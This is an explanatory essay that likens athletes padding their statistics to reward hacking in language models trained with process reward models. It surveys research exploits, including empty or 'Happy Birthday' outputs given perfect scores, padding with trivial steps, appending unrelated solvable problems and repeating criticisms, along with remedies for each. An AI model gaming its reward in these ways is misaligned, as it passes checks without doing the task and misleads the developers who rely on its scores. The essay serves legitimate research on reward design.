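So far, the statistics have measured play that would have happened anyway. But players, managers and clubs know what the league counts, and they often have money at stake. They can improve a statistic by avoiding useful actions that might lower it, adding useless actions that raise it, or influencing the person who records it.

### The heave rule

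A basketball player who gets the ball far from the basket with a second or two left in a quarter usually has time only for a very long shot, called a *heave*. A miss hardly hurts his team because the quarter is over, but until 2025 the NBA counted it against his shooting percentage.

Suppose a player has made 200 of 500 three-point shots, or 40%. If he then misses ten heaves, his percentage drops to 39.2%. Players made 3.9% of heaves in 2024–25, so his team could expect only about 1.2 points from ten of them.

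Many players protected their shooting percentages. Even Shane Battier, a forward known for caring little about his statistics, used to release the ball just after the buzzer so that the shot wouldn't count, according to a 2009 article by Michael Lewis that Keane (2025) quotes. Small differences in a percentage can be worth a lot of money. Maurice Harkless kept a $500,000 bonus in 2017 by taking no three-pointers in the last game of the season, according to Lean Blog's *You Get What You Incentivize* (2017).

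Since the 2025–26 season, a missed heave has counted against the team but not the player. CBS Sports' *NBA to count missed end-of-quarter heaves as team field goals* (2025) gives the league's three conditions:

- The player shoots in the last three seconds of one of the first three quarters.
- He shoots from beyond the outer edge of the centre circle, extended across the court, which is about 36 feet from the basket.
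- The play began in his team's own half.

The rule changed only how a missed heave is credited. The shot is still worth three points and is as hard to make as before.

The NBA first tried the rule in the G League, its development league, where heaves rose by 44%. In the NBA itself, players took 294 heaves through November 2025, up from 151 in the same part of the previous season, according to league data given to the sports site CHGO. They made seven, compared with three the season before, which is too few to show whether their accuracy changed.

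Counts like these could also rise because players had more chances to shoot. James Kemper and Noah Liptack therefore looked at the share of chances that players took, using data from 2015–16 through 2025–26. According to their abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Incentives matter, installment #1637* (2026) reprints, players shot on 58% of chances before the rule and 94% after it. Before the rule, efficient shooters and players in contract years were the most reluctant to shoot. Afterwards, efficient shooters were hardly more reluctant than anyone else.

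A before-and-after comparison can still mistake some other change for the effect of the rule. Players may have been becoming more willing to take long shots anyway. Kemper and Liptack used the fourth quarter as a check, because misses there still count against the player. If players had become more willing in general, heaves should have risen there too, but they jumped only in the quarters the rule covers. The fourth quarter isn't a perfect comparison, since a team two points behind at the end has to shoot and a team ten ahead has no reason to. But this was also true before the rule, so it shouldn't produce a sudden difference in 2025.

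This is unusually good evidence that a statistic was changing how people played, but weaker evidence of how much they would sacrifice for it. Players took 640 shots in 2024–25 that met the first two conditions. If that number rose in proportion to the change from 58% to 94%, there would be about 400 more heaves and 47 more points across the league's 1,230 games. A player who costs his team a tenth of a point to protect his statistics might be a little selfish, but we can't conclude that he would also pass up a good shot.

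The new record is also biased, because a made heave still counts for the player. Nikola Jokić made three of his 25 long shots in 2024–25. If all had qualified under the new rule, his record would have shown three makes and no misses. A player 37 feet from the basket might now shoot from there even when he has time to move closer, because a miss from 35 feet would count against him. Adjusting for difficulty, as expected goals models do in soccer, would avoid this. If a heave had a 3.9% chance of going in, a miss would lower the player's rating by 0.039 and a make would raise it by 0.961, so heaves would not change an average player's rating on average.

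### A shot at the wrong basket

In 2003, Ricky Davis of the Cleveland Cavaliers shot at the basket his own team was defending, hoping to miss and get the rebound, as Deseret News reported the next day. Two seconds remained in a 122–95 win over Utah, and he had 28 points, 12 assists and nine rebounds. One more rebound would have given him his first *triple-double*, which means reaching double figures in three statistics.

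Davis's stunt failed because league rules credited him with neither a shot nor a rebound, and the Cavaliers fined him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Davis Is Fined by Cavaliers for Stat Stunt*. The following season, Bob Sura apologized for padding his own statistics to try to reach a triple-double, which AccessWDUN describes as part of a growing list of such efforts.

A player can pad their rebound count by missing a shot on purpose and getting the rebound. At best the team has the ball again, so its chance of winning doesn't rise, but the player is credited with a rebound. The ban on shooting at the wrong basket stops only the most obvious version, because a player can also miss on purpose at the right one. Crediting players with the change in their team's chance of winning would remove the gain from both kinds of deliberate miss. A language model can pad its reward in much the same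 way when the reward is the sum of the scores for its steps.

### Pitching for the save

A statistic for baseball pitchers may have changed how managers use them. The sportswriter Jerome Holtzman invented the *save* because he thought wins were a poor measure of relief pitchers, who replace the starting pitcher during a game. According to *Save evolves from stat to game-changer*, the reliever Roy Face had allowed the tying or go-ahead run in 10 of the 18 games he won. The save became official in 1969. A reliever usually earns one by entering with a lead of three runs or fewer, pitching at least one inning, and finishing the win.

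In the 1960s and 1970s, managers used their best relievers as "firemen", who came in as early as the sixth or seventh inning to stop a rally. By the late 1980s, the best reliever, now called the closer, pitched mainly in the ninth inning with a lead of three runs or fewer, according to *Saves Above Expected*. Before 1986, pitchers with at least 30 saves in a season averaged about one and a half innings per game. FanGraphs' *On the Closer Position* puts the average between 1.03 and 1.07 innings from 1995 to 2008.

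Judging relievers by saves can keep a team's best reliever out of the highest-leverage moments. A pitcher who protects a one-run lead in the seventh inning with the bases loaded earns no save if someone else finishes the game. *Saving Face* describes managers who hold the closer back in such situations, and notes that closers can point to their saves when their contracts are up for renewal.

It is hard to tell how much of the change the save caused, because every team adopted the statistic at once and the one-inning closer took about two decades to become standard. Bill James Online points to free agency, which began in 1976 and made good relievers more expensive, so clubs used them less when little was at stake. Baseball Prospectus reports that Dennis Eckersley, whose success in Oakland other clubs copied, said he wouldn't have lasted if he had regularly pitched two or three innings. Both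 explanations account well for shorter appearances, but not for why clubs preferred to use closers in the ninth inning with a small lead.

Ari Kaplan, who worked for the Baltimore Orioles in 1990, recalls in *Calculate Fan Save Value* that he saw teams bring in a reliever with two out in the ninth and a two-run lead so that he could get the save. Kaplan says the pitchers they took out were usually doing fine. A manager who wanted to protect his closer's arm would have left the other pitcher in.

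### Who keeps the record?

Some statistics can rise without anyone playing differently. For example, an NBA player gets an *assist* if the scorekeeper, who is employed by the home team, judges that his pass contributed directly to a basket.

Van Bommel and Bornn (2016), in *Adjusting for Scorekeeper Bias in NBA Box Scores*, used tracking cameras to compare similar passes in different arenas. Their data included 82,493 passes from the 2015–16 season after which the receiver scored within seven seconds without passing again. Scorekeepers recorded 65.6% of these as assists. Their model estimated each pass's chance of being recorded as an assist from details such as how long the shooter held the ball, how often he dribbled and how close the defenders were. It also accounted for the passer, the teams, and each scorekeeper's *generosity* towards both teams and *bias* towards the home team.

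Compared with an average scorekeeper, New Orleans's gave the home team 2.32 more assists per game and Utah's gave the home team 3.44 fewer. Teams averaged 22.05 assists per game. Utah's Gordon Hayward had 287 recorded assists that season and missed out on about 25 more because of his own club's scorekeeper. So not all home scorekeepers are generous to their employers, and some players would benefit if scorekeepers elsewhere were stricter.

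These effects are unlikely to be due to chance, because estimates of scorekeepers' generosity correlated at 0.78 to 0.89 between seasons, and estimates of their bias at 0.46 to 0.63. Most decisions still depend on the play itself. The model misclassified 7.0% of passes without the scorekeeper effects and 6.6% with them.

Van Bommel and Bornn had weaker evidence on blocked shots, because they analysed those only by team and without the tracking data. A team may have many recorded blocks at home because the scorekeeper is generous or because it has an excellent shot-blocker. College basketball allows a further comparison, since some games take place on neutral courts. *Home Sweet Home* (Van Bommel, Bornn and colleagues, 2019) examined 141,640 college games. Home teams had 15.1% more assists and 18.8% more blocks than visitors, while their advantages in more objective statistics were between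 0.9% and 7.9%. Most of the gap in assists and blocks was between home and neutral courts, which suggests that scorekeepers favour the home team more than they penalize the visitors. Some of the gap is not bias, because home teams also play better.

The timing of assists also suggests that scorekeepers favour home players. In an analysis by The Ringer (2020), home players were more likely than visitors to get an assist when the shot came a second or two after the pass, which leaves more to the scorekeeper's judgement. By then, the overall home advantage in NBA assists had fallen to about 2%, from 3–4% for most of the 2010s.

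Round numbers seem to matter to scorekeepers too. Temple University's *Do NBA scorekeepers pad stats?* summarizes a study in which George Diemer and two co-authors examined each team's top two rebounders from 2000–01 to 2017–18. They concluded that scorekeepers push players who are close to ten rebounds into double figures, but only for the home team. If the players themselves were chasing the tenth rebound, as Davis did, the pattern should also appear in away games.

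None of this shows that players or clubs ask for favours, since a scorekeeper may simply like the home team or have other motives. In 1997, a Vancouver scorekeeper gave a visiting player, Nick Van Exel, 23 assists as a protest against inaccurate statistics. Several of the assists were absurd, but the league never corrected the record.

### Paid to shoot?

Pay could distort more important decisions than heaves, such as whether to shoot or pass to a teammate in a better position. The first part of *Selfish Play Increases during High-Stakes NBA Games* (Uhlmann and Barnes, 2014) compares each playoff team's passing in the regular season with its passing in the playoffs, when winning matters most and more people are watching. Across 144 such comparisons over nine seasons, assists per basket fell from 0.59 in the regular season to 0.54 in the playoffs.

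The second part of the study covered 131 players who signed new contracts after the 2003–04 or 2004–05 season. After adjusting for previous salary, playing time, turnovers and whether the player was a centre, each additional basket was associated with about $22,000 more in salary, and each additional assist with about $6,100 less. The result for assists was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08), but there was a significant indirect effect, in which players who passed more scored less and lower scoring was associated with lower pay.

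Uhlmann and Barnes conclude that clubs reward selfish play and that players respond when the stakes are highest. The salary figures do suggest that clubs paid more for scoring than for passing. The playoff figures are harder to interpret because dividing assists by baskets adjusts for lower scoring, but not for better defences that cut off passes and force players to create their own shots. Assists also leave out much of what teammates do for each other. Christopher Porter, a teamwork researcher, gives the examples of helping on defence and blocking defenders' paths to free a shooter in Science News' *Basketball players richly rewarded for selfishness in playoffs*.

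The two parts also use different data, so the study can't show that the players with the most to gain from scoring were the ones who stopped passing. A better test would follow the same players into and out of contract years and use tracking data to check whether they shot when a teammate was in a better position.

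## How do language models exploit step rewards?

Athletes pad their statistics gradually, but a language model can learn to pad its reward within a few dozen training updates. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. Training makes high-scoring text more likely, even when it scores well for bad reasons, so the model doesn't need to understand the metric or intend to cheat.

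### Why training presses harder than a career

A basketball player who takes 15 shots a game for 15 full seasons takes about 18,000 shots. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained mathematics models on 512 answers per update, eight for each of 64 problems. One of the models began to exploit its process reward model at step 270, after about 138,000 scored answers. If one answer in 10,000 contains something that the reward model wrongly scores highly, about 14 of those 138,000 answers will contain it, even before training makes it more common.

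Training also responds to the score much more directly than a player does. A player who protects his shooting percentage might get a better contract in two years, but he also wants to win, and his coach can bench him. In training, each update compares the eight answers to a problem and immediately makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Usually the only restraint is a small penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour.

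For this reason, a scorer can work well for choosing answers and still fail in training. When Cheng and colleagues used their process reward model to pick the best of 1,024 answers to each MATH problem, the chosen answer was correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for a single answer. The process reward model was also slightly better than earlier models at finding the first error in a solution. But the model that wrote the answers had never been trained on the scorer's ratings, so it had not learned to produce whatever the scorer overrates.

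### Near-perfect scores for wrong answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a process reward model is the only source of reward. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 problems, and tracked its accuracy without using that accuracy in training. They tested two process reward models. Skywork's estimates the chance of success, so they used its score for the last step as the reward. Qwen's checks for errors, so they used its lowest score for any step.

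| Scorer | Reward | Accuracy | What the model learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | From about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% | Elaborate but flawed solutions |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% | One empty sentence |

The paper's headline result, rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, combines the two runs. In the Qwen run, the model learned to stop after saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That statement contains no error, so it got a perfect score.

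To find out what the Skywork scorer was rewarding, the researchers had the trained model solve problems from AIME 2025 and then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, came from style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but much of it may have come from content that merely looked like progress, since accuracy on the training problems hardly rose.

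AIME problems are very hard for a model this small, so the low accuracy is not very surprising. With 30 problems, 3–4% is about one correct answer. The experiment shows that these scorers can give failed solutions high scores, but not whether a model would still learn to exploit them if it could often earn the reward by solving problems correctly.

Tests on ordinary solutions revealed fewer problems. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded such solutions, the scores from Qwen's scorer and a larger Skywork one mostly changed by less than 0.1, so style seemed to have little effect on either. Removing the question lowered the Qwen scores by only 0.07 on average, which did look worrying. Direct attacks, which searched for strings of text that raise the score, had mixed success.

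### More steps, fewer steps and the wrong problem

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, worked with a stronger model and found several ways to exploit the formula that turns step scores into a reward. Their reward model checks each step in writing and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. For correctly formatted solutions, one version of the reward was

reward = 0.6 · verdict + 0.4 · (steps marked correct / all steps)

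The model responded by writing more steps. One problem was to find the sum of the number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model's solution had 19 steps after 80 training steps and 39 after 270. Both solutions reached the correct answer, 70. The longer one used whole steps for statements like "97 is another number in base *b*".

Adding correct steps raises the reward because it increases the share of steps that are correct. If one step in four is wrong, that share is 75%, and adding six trivial correct steps raises it to 90%. This adds only 0.06 to the reward. However, if all 16 answers to a problem get the same verdict, their rewards differ only in the share of correct steps. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns even small differences in that share into advantages of ordinary size.

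A different formula produced the opposite behaviour. It gave each step +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps in the solution, and compared the result with the average over all steps in all solutions. A correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1, while a solution written as one correct step earned 1. The model learned to put its whole solution into a single step.

In other runs, the reward was only the verdict, with no format rules. The model learned to attempt the given problem and then add an unrelated one that it could solve. For example, it answered a question about a woman's walk with 2.5 instead of 204, and then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½. The reward model scored the matrix problem as perfect. Ricky Davis's shot at the wrong basket was also a success at the wrong task, but he got no credit for it.

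With the two reward models that check steps, training rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. A reward model that gave only a verdict, without checking steps, also failed, but not until about training step 400. The failures therefore came from how the whole response was judged, not from adding up step scores. Rahman and colleagues blocked this exploit by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it.

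### A reward model that repeated itself

Reward models can also learn to pad if developers train them with step-like rewards. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to criticize two responses and pick the better one. The model can often guess the right response for bad reasons, so they added a process reward for making the same criticisms as a human reviewer.

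The process reward was at first the share of the human's criticisms that the model also made. The model learned to list a huge number of criticisms, which raised this share but made it worse at judging. The F1 score then replaced this measure. It also depends on the share of the model's criticisms that match the human's, so long lists of irrelevant points no longer raised the reward. But late in training, the model began to repeat identical criticisms. Its responses became very long, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

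A model can inflate its F1 score by repeating itself, just as it can inflate its share of correct steps by adding trivial ones. Suppose a model makes four criticisms and one matches the human's. If it repeats that one eight more times and the scorer counts every copy, 9 of its 12 criticisms match.

Wang and colleagues changed the scorer's instructions to make it check for repeated arguments first. This targets the exploit they had seen, but a model could still make the same point in different words. Their main method also gives the process reward only when the model picks the right response, though it isn't clear whether they used this safeguard in the run where the model repeated its criticisms.

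### Taking the lowest score

Adding up raw step scores rewards extra steps, as the earlier arithmetic showed. It also lets high-scoring steps make up for wrong ones, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out. Cheng and colleagues instead judge a solution by its lowest step score. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that score as its credit, and later steps get zero. (In practice, they use a weighted sum that leans heavily towards the lowest scores.)

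Suppose a solution has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7.

| Response | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| The four steps | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| The four steps and three fillers worth 0.9 each | 4.5 | −0.6 |
| The first step alone | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step prevents padding, since filler steps can't raise that score. But it encourages stopping early, because every further step could lower the score. It also discourages useful but risky steps. If an unusual idea scores 0.4, the solution can't get more than 0.4 even if the idea works, whereas a dull solution that makes no progress may get 0.9. Conditional Reward Modeling has a similar weakness.

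In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on the sum of the step scores collapsed at step 25. The scorer, a process reward model, gave higher scores to planning than to attempted solutions, so the language model learned to plan and never solve anything. By step 80, its average on five tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. Training on the lowest step score was stable for more than 200 steps, but by step 270 the model was writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer processes text from left to right, so it gives a harmless opening a high score before it can detect that no solution follows. The same thing eventually happened in every experiment that relied on the scorer alone.

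The survey says the lowest-score rule suppresses reward hacking, but "delays" would be more accurate. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) used the same training code with another scorer trained on PRM800K's human labels. Under the rule, training of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed in fewer than 50 steps.

The baseline can also create an exploit. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting an average step reward at every step, which penalized solutions with more steps. Suppose the average is 0.1 and two solutions each have a total reward of 0.6. After the subtraction, a two-step solution ends up with 0.4 and a five-step solution with 0.1. The model therefore learned to write one very long step. They fixed this by applying the baseline to tokens and dividing by the maximum response length, so that the number of steps no longer mattered.

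### Capping and differencing

Earlier, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that models could earn high rewards by repeating correct but unnecessary steps, and proposed two ways to limit the total reward.

The first is to cap the scores. With a threshold of 0.7, for example, the method counts every higher score as 0.7, then subtracts 0.7 from every score. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 become 0, 0 and −0.3. A filler step that scores 0.9 therefore no longer raises the total reward. But no step can earn a positive reward either, so a model can avoid the penalty for a risky step with a modest score by writing nothing.

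The second remedy is to reward the change in score from one step to the next. As with win probability added, a model can't raise the total just by adding steps. Unlike a cap, this doesn't penalize every step with a modest score, but a step that the scorer underrates still gets too little credit.

Gao and colleagues reported improvements in all the models they trained, which had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They also rewarded correct final answers, so their results don't show that capping and differencing are enough on their own. Neither method corrects the scorer's mistakes. If the scorer gives an empty sentence a perfect score, capping leaves that sentence unpenalized, and differencing still counts reaching it as good.

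### Training the scorer against an opponent

The remedies described so far change how the scores are used. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, try to improve the scores themselves. A second model, the generator, tries to change a correct step into a wrong one that the scorer will accept. It gets +1 if it succeeds, 0 if the scorer catches the error and −1 if the step is still correct. The scorer gets +1 for each right judgement and −1 for each wrong one. The two models take turns learning, and the scorer also trains on correct steps and older errors so that it still recognises them.

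The errors became subtler as training went on. In one problem, a die changes after its first roll, and the task is to find the chance that the second roll is a 2. An early error was a miscount of the odd faces. A later error was to take the plain average of the correct chances for the two possible cases. That average is ¼, but the right answer is 2/9 because one case is twice as likely as the other.

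Juneja and colleagues used the scorer to train a 12-billion-parameter model, which then solved 86.8% of MATH problems, compared with 80.0% when trained on final answers and 83.0% with the best rival process reward model. The scorer still missed some errors, especially theorems used where they don't apply. In one case, it accepted the use of a test for alternating series on a series whose signs don't alternate with every term.

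This kind of training also doesn't target padding, because the generator loses a point for every correct step and so isn't rewarded for correct but useless ones. An automatic check also requires the generator's errors to resemble the original step and to be between half and twice its length. This keeps the errors realistic but excludes strange responses like "Happy Birthday", which are the kind a model may find when it trains against the scorer. Risky steps shouldn't be penalized if they are correct and the scorer recognizes this, since it scores steps on correctness rather than caution.

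A scorer that is less accurate on ordinary solutions may even hold up better in training. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a scorer without human labels or known answers, using a language model's probabilities that steps are correct. They say it may be worse at locating errors than the best scorers trained on labels. Yet two mathematics models completed training on its scores alone without signs of reward hacking. A general-purpose model learned to exploit it, and the researchers can't fully explain why the scorer was more robust.

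### Keeping a verified answer in the reward

The most direct protection is to keep checking some final answers. Cheng and colleagues did this for about 800 of their 8,000 problems and used the lowest step score throughout. Training stayed about as stable as with verified answers alone. A risky step that works can earn the reward for a correct answer, but an irrelevant response like "Thank you" can't.

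Whether this stops padding depends on how much the steps can add to the reward. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and each step adds a tenth of its score. A correct solution with five steps scored 0.9 each earns 1.45, but a wrong one padded to 20 such steps earns 1.8. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar failure when they added up the step scores. Their runs collapsed at training step 25, with or without the verified answers.

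Even with the lowest score, the weight given to step scores matters. In another run with verified answers, they doubled that weight, and training collapsed at step 365. Five updates earlier, the model had begun to write long, repetitive responses that still passed the answer check. Giving such responses zero reward didn't help much, because the model found kinds of repetition that the detector missed. In Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments, verified answers for 10% of the problems also failed to prevent reward hacking in at least one run on each of two models.

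Verified answers add a signal that competes with the scorer's but leave the scorer's existing errors in place. They also require tasks whose results someone can check.

A developer can also phase out the step rewards. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent whose reward gave a fixed weight to the quality of its steps. After update 30, its step reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence, but often stopped before committing to a final edit. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem. The agent still benefits from the step scores early in training, but can't exploit them once the weight is zero. However, the researchers chose this schedule after seeing when the first run went wrong, and training with another task or scorer might go wrong much sooner.

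## Do step rewards train better models?

A step reward that resists exploitation is useful only if it trains a better model than an outcome reward would, or trains a model faster. The strongest evidence that developers can do without step rewards is DeepSeek-R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on AIME 2024. DeepSeek tried process reward models and dropped them.

### DeepSeek's case for outcome rewards

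*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an earlier version that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone. Its reward depended on whether the final answer was right (or whether a program passed its tests) and whether the response had the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, even though GRPO gave every token in a response the same credit and responses could eventually reach 65,536 tokens.

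DeepSeek gives three reasons for dropping process reward models. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps by hand. Finally, DeepSeek considers reward hacking inevitable with a learned process reward model, and retraining that model takes extra computation and complicates training. DeepSeek found process reward models good at ranking finished answers and guiding searches, but not useful enough in large-scale training to justify the extra computation.

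The worry about reward hacking is reasonable at the scale of R1-Zero's training. It took 10,400 updates with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers, almost 40 times as many as it took for one of Cheng and colleagues' models to start exploiting its scorer. DeepSeek did use learned reward models for general questions, but it limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 updates in the final training stage because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

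But R1-Zero shows only that outcome rewards can work very well on problems with checkable answers. Step rewards might still have added something. DeepSeek describes its failed attempt at them in one paragraph, without figures, and cautions that the failure doesn't rule the approach out. The objection about reward hacking applies to learned scorers in general, and DeepSeek avoided learned *outcome* reward models for reasoning tasks for the same reason. The objection is much weaker against methods such as VinePPO, which get step credit from rollouts and a check of the final answer.

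The other two objections depend on the task. An agent's run is already divided into turns, so nobody has to decide where a step begins. Step labels may also become cheaper. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge each step of a solution and then the final outcome, but rewarded it only for judging the outcome correctly. Checking steps carefully helps the model judge the outcome, so this training can improve its step checks too. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 3,200 solutions did well on ProcessBench, but that doesn't show how well another model would learn from its scores.

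### Choosing answers and training models

The early results in favour of step feedback conflict less with DeepSeek's experience than they seem to. In 2022, Uesato and co-authors compared the two kinds of feedback on school-level word problems, in experiments that included training. Outcome feedback led to about as many correct final answers as step feedback and needed less labelling. But they needed step feedback, or a reward model that imitated it, to get sound reasoning as well.

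*Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman and co-authors, followed in 2023. Its process reward model picked correct solutions from a set of finished ones more often than an outcome reward model did, but the researchers didn't use it to train the model that wrote them. The result supports using step rewards to rank answers, which DeepSeek also found worthwhile. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the paper in a section on rewards for training, where a reader could easily mistake it for evidence that step rewards train better models.

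PRIME, a 2025 method by Cui and co-authors, routinely retrains the reward model during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes PRIME's step rewards as derived from the policy's own answers and labels for whether those answers were right, so nobody has to label steps. Each token's reward comes from comparing the probabilities that the reward model and a fixed reference model give it. If the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the reward is proportional to log 2. Adding these rewards over an answer gives the log-ratio for the whole answer, which training can fit to the outcome labels.

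Updating the reward model lets it correct errors that the policy has started to exploit. But a token can score well merely because it is common in correct answers. *RSPO* (2026), which proposes another method for agents, says that dense rewards like PRIME's can speed up training but may conflict with the outcome reward.

### TRACE and long searches

The case for step rewards is stronger for agents. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained agents to answer questions by searching a collection of documents, with up to 60 tool calls per run. Their method uses the known right answer to measure progress. After each call, a frozen copy of the starting model estimates how likely the right answer is, given the run so far. The remaining gap d is minus the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant. The credit for a call is

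credit = log(d before / d after)

Suppose an agent makes four calls. The first search finds a useful link but leaves the gap at 4. Opening the link cuts the gap to 2, a redundant search leaves it at 2, and opening another document cuts it to 1. The credits are 0, 0.69, 0 and 0.69. They add up to log(4/1), or 1.39, and more redundant searches wouldn't raise the total.

The first search gets nothing, although it found the link. TRACE therefore averages each call's credit with the credits of the next two, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64, which gives the first search 0.23. The cost is that a useless call can now earn credit by coming just before a useful one. TRACE multiplies the result by 0.2 and adds it to the usual GRPO advantage, so the final answer still matters. (The last few calls also get extra credit or blame for the outcome.)

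The table compares methods that started from the same models and used the same training data, tools and outcome reward. GSPO is another method that uses only outcome rewards. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on BrowseComp-Plus, a search test with a fixed set of documents, and the average score on that test and three others that use the open web.

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | GSPO | GiGPO | TRACE |
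|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, BrowseComp-Plus | 7.2 | 30.0 | 29.7 | 27.7 | 35.6 |
| 4 billion parameters, average | 13.4 | 29.5 | 28.2 | 26.5 | 34.0 |
| 30 billion parameters, BrowseComp-Plus | 8.4 | 36.4 | 39.7 | 33.0 | 42.6 |
| 30 billion parameters, average | 16.7 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 29.7 | 38.1 |

Outcome rewards alone produced most of the improvement over the untrained models, raising the averages by about 16 points. TRACE added another 4.5 points for the smaller model and 4.8 for the larger one, compared with the better outcome-only method for each. Its models also learned faster. On BrowseComp-Plus, the larger TRACE model was more accurate after 160 updates than the outcome-only baseline was after 200.

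The same number of updates can take more computation with TRACE than with GRPO, because TRACE has to score the run after every tool call. In the smaller model's training, TRACE's runs also grew longer sooner than GRPO's. Training lasted only a few hundred updates, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, so GRPO might have caught up later, although Tao and colleagues describe TRACE's curves as levelling off higher.

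### Where finer credit made no difference or did harm

GiGPO did worse than GRPO here on all four tests at both model sizes, although it had clearly beaten GRPO in the simulated home and shop. The eight losses amount to only two comparisons, because the four tests for each size all measure the same trained model.

GiGPO compares actions from repeated states as well as whole runs, so Tao and colleagues aren't quite right to explain the result by saying that it works mainly at the level of whole runs. It more likely failed to help because searches rarely repeat a state exactly, which would leave few actions to compare. That wouldn't explain why it did worse than GRPO, but chance or misleading matches between states might.

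TRACE's results also depended on its settings. With the longest look-ahead tested, its score on BrowseComp-Plus fell to 28.9, below GRPO's 30.0, probably because calls got credit for later progress they had little to do with. Giving the step credit more weight raised the score from 33.6 to 35.6, but increasing the weight further lowered it to 31.1. These are single training runs, so small differences mean little, but they suggest that training with a badly tuned step reward can work worse than training without one.

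### Checking a judge's choice with reruns

In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) use a language model as a judge but don't let it set the reward. Their method, PROVER, gives the judge a successful run and failed runs on the same task, and prompts it to pick the few turns that made the difference. PROVER then restores the environment to just before and just after each of those turns, and samples new continuations from both points. If the success rate is higher from the later point, PROVER multiplies the difference by a fixed weight and adds it to that turn's GRPO advantage.

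The judge can waste reruns by picking the wrong turns, but it can't directly give those turns a high score. PROVER still slightly favours the turns the judge picks, because it ignores negative differences. Suppose these turns have no effect, the chance of success is 50%, and PROVER samples four continuations from each point. The difference averages zero, but counting negative results as zero leaves an average bonus of about 0.14. Ignoring negative differences also means that turns that hurt the run's chances keep any positive credit they got from GRPO.

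Jung and colleagues tested PROVER on ALFWorld, WebShop and a search task. Its average score was 9.9% higher than GRPO's with a 2-billion-parameter model and 7.1% higher with a 4-billion-parameter model. These are relative gains, so a 9.9% gain would raise a 60% success rate to about 66%.

PROVER also had the highest average at both sizes when GRPO was given as many extra runs as PROVER used for its checks. This control matters because extra runs can improve training even when they aren't used to assign credit. But the headline percentages compare PROVER with ordinary GRPO, so some of the reported gain may come from the extra runs.

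### Better models or faster learning?

GRPO's credit is noisy but about right on average, so reducing the noise should mainly speed up learning. If training stops before the slower method has caught up, the faster one will seem to have a higher final accuracy.

For some methods, the only reported gain is in efficiency. Zhang describes CARL, which updates an agent only on the actions where it was most uncertain. It performed as well as training on all actions, with 72% fewer gradient updates. The agent still had to complete its runs, so the total saving was probably smaller. Like TRACE, process advantage verifiers and VinePPO improved both speed and final accuracy.

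Noise can affect the final result if it makes training go wrong. Zhang cites a study in which agents trained with whole-run credit fell into an "echo trap": they repeated the same actions because the updates were too noisy to separate useful actions from redundant ones. In such cases, training longer with GRPO might not close the gap. Systematic errors in step rewards can also make the final result better or worse.

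### What 42 papers reported

Zhang also checked how 42 papers on credit assignment for language models tested their methods.

| What the paper did | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Compared the method with credit for whole runs | 40 |
| Tested the effect of the credit method separately (an ablation) | 39 |
| Fully matched the model, data and budget | 19 |
| Gave a figure for the method's extra cost | 21 |
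| Repeated the training | 10 |
| Reported no uncertainty | 21 |

Another 21 papers only partly matched the model, data and budget. Seven repeated only the evaluation, which measures how much a trained model's score varies, but not how much results vary between training runs. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated the training, compared with nine of the other 27.

Nearly every paper had an ablation, but an ablation with one training run per version can easily mislead. Suppose scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of two points, and a researcher tries five versions of a method that has no effect. The best of the five will beat a single baseline run by about 2.3 points on average, and gains of that size are common in this literature.

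The 42 papers aren't a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field, and a paper that doesn't report something isn't necessarily wrong. But the audit is a good reason to distrust small gains, and a reason not to rank methods by gains from different papers, which used different models, tasks and budgets. Zhang found no systematic answer to the most practical question, whether a fixed amount of computation is better used for more runs with crude credit or fewer runs with precise credit.

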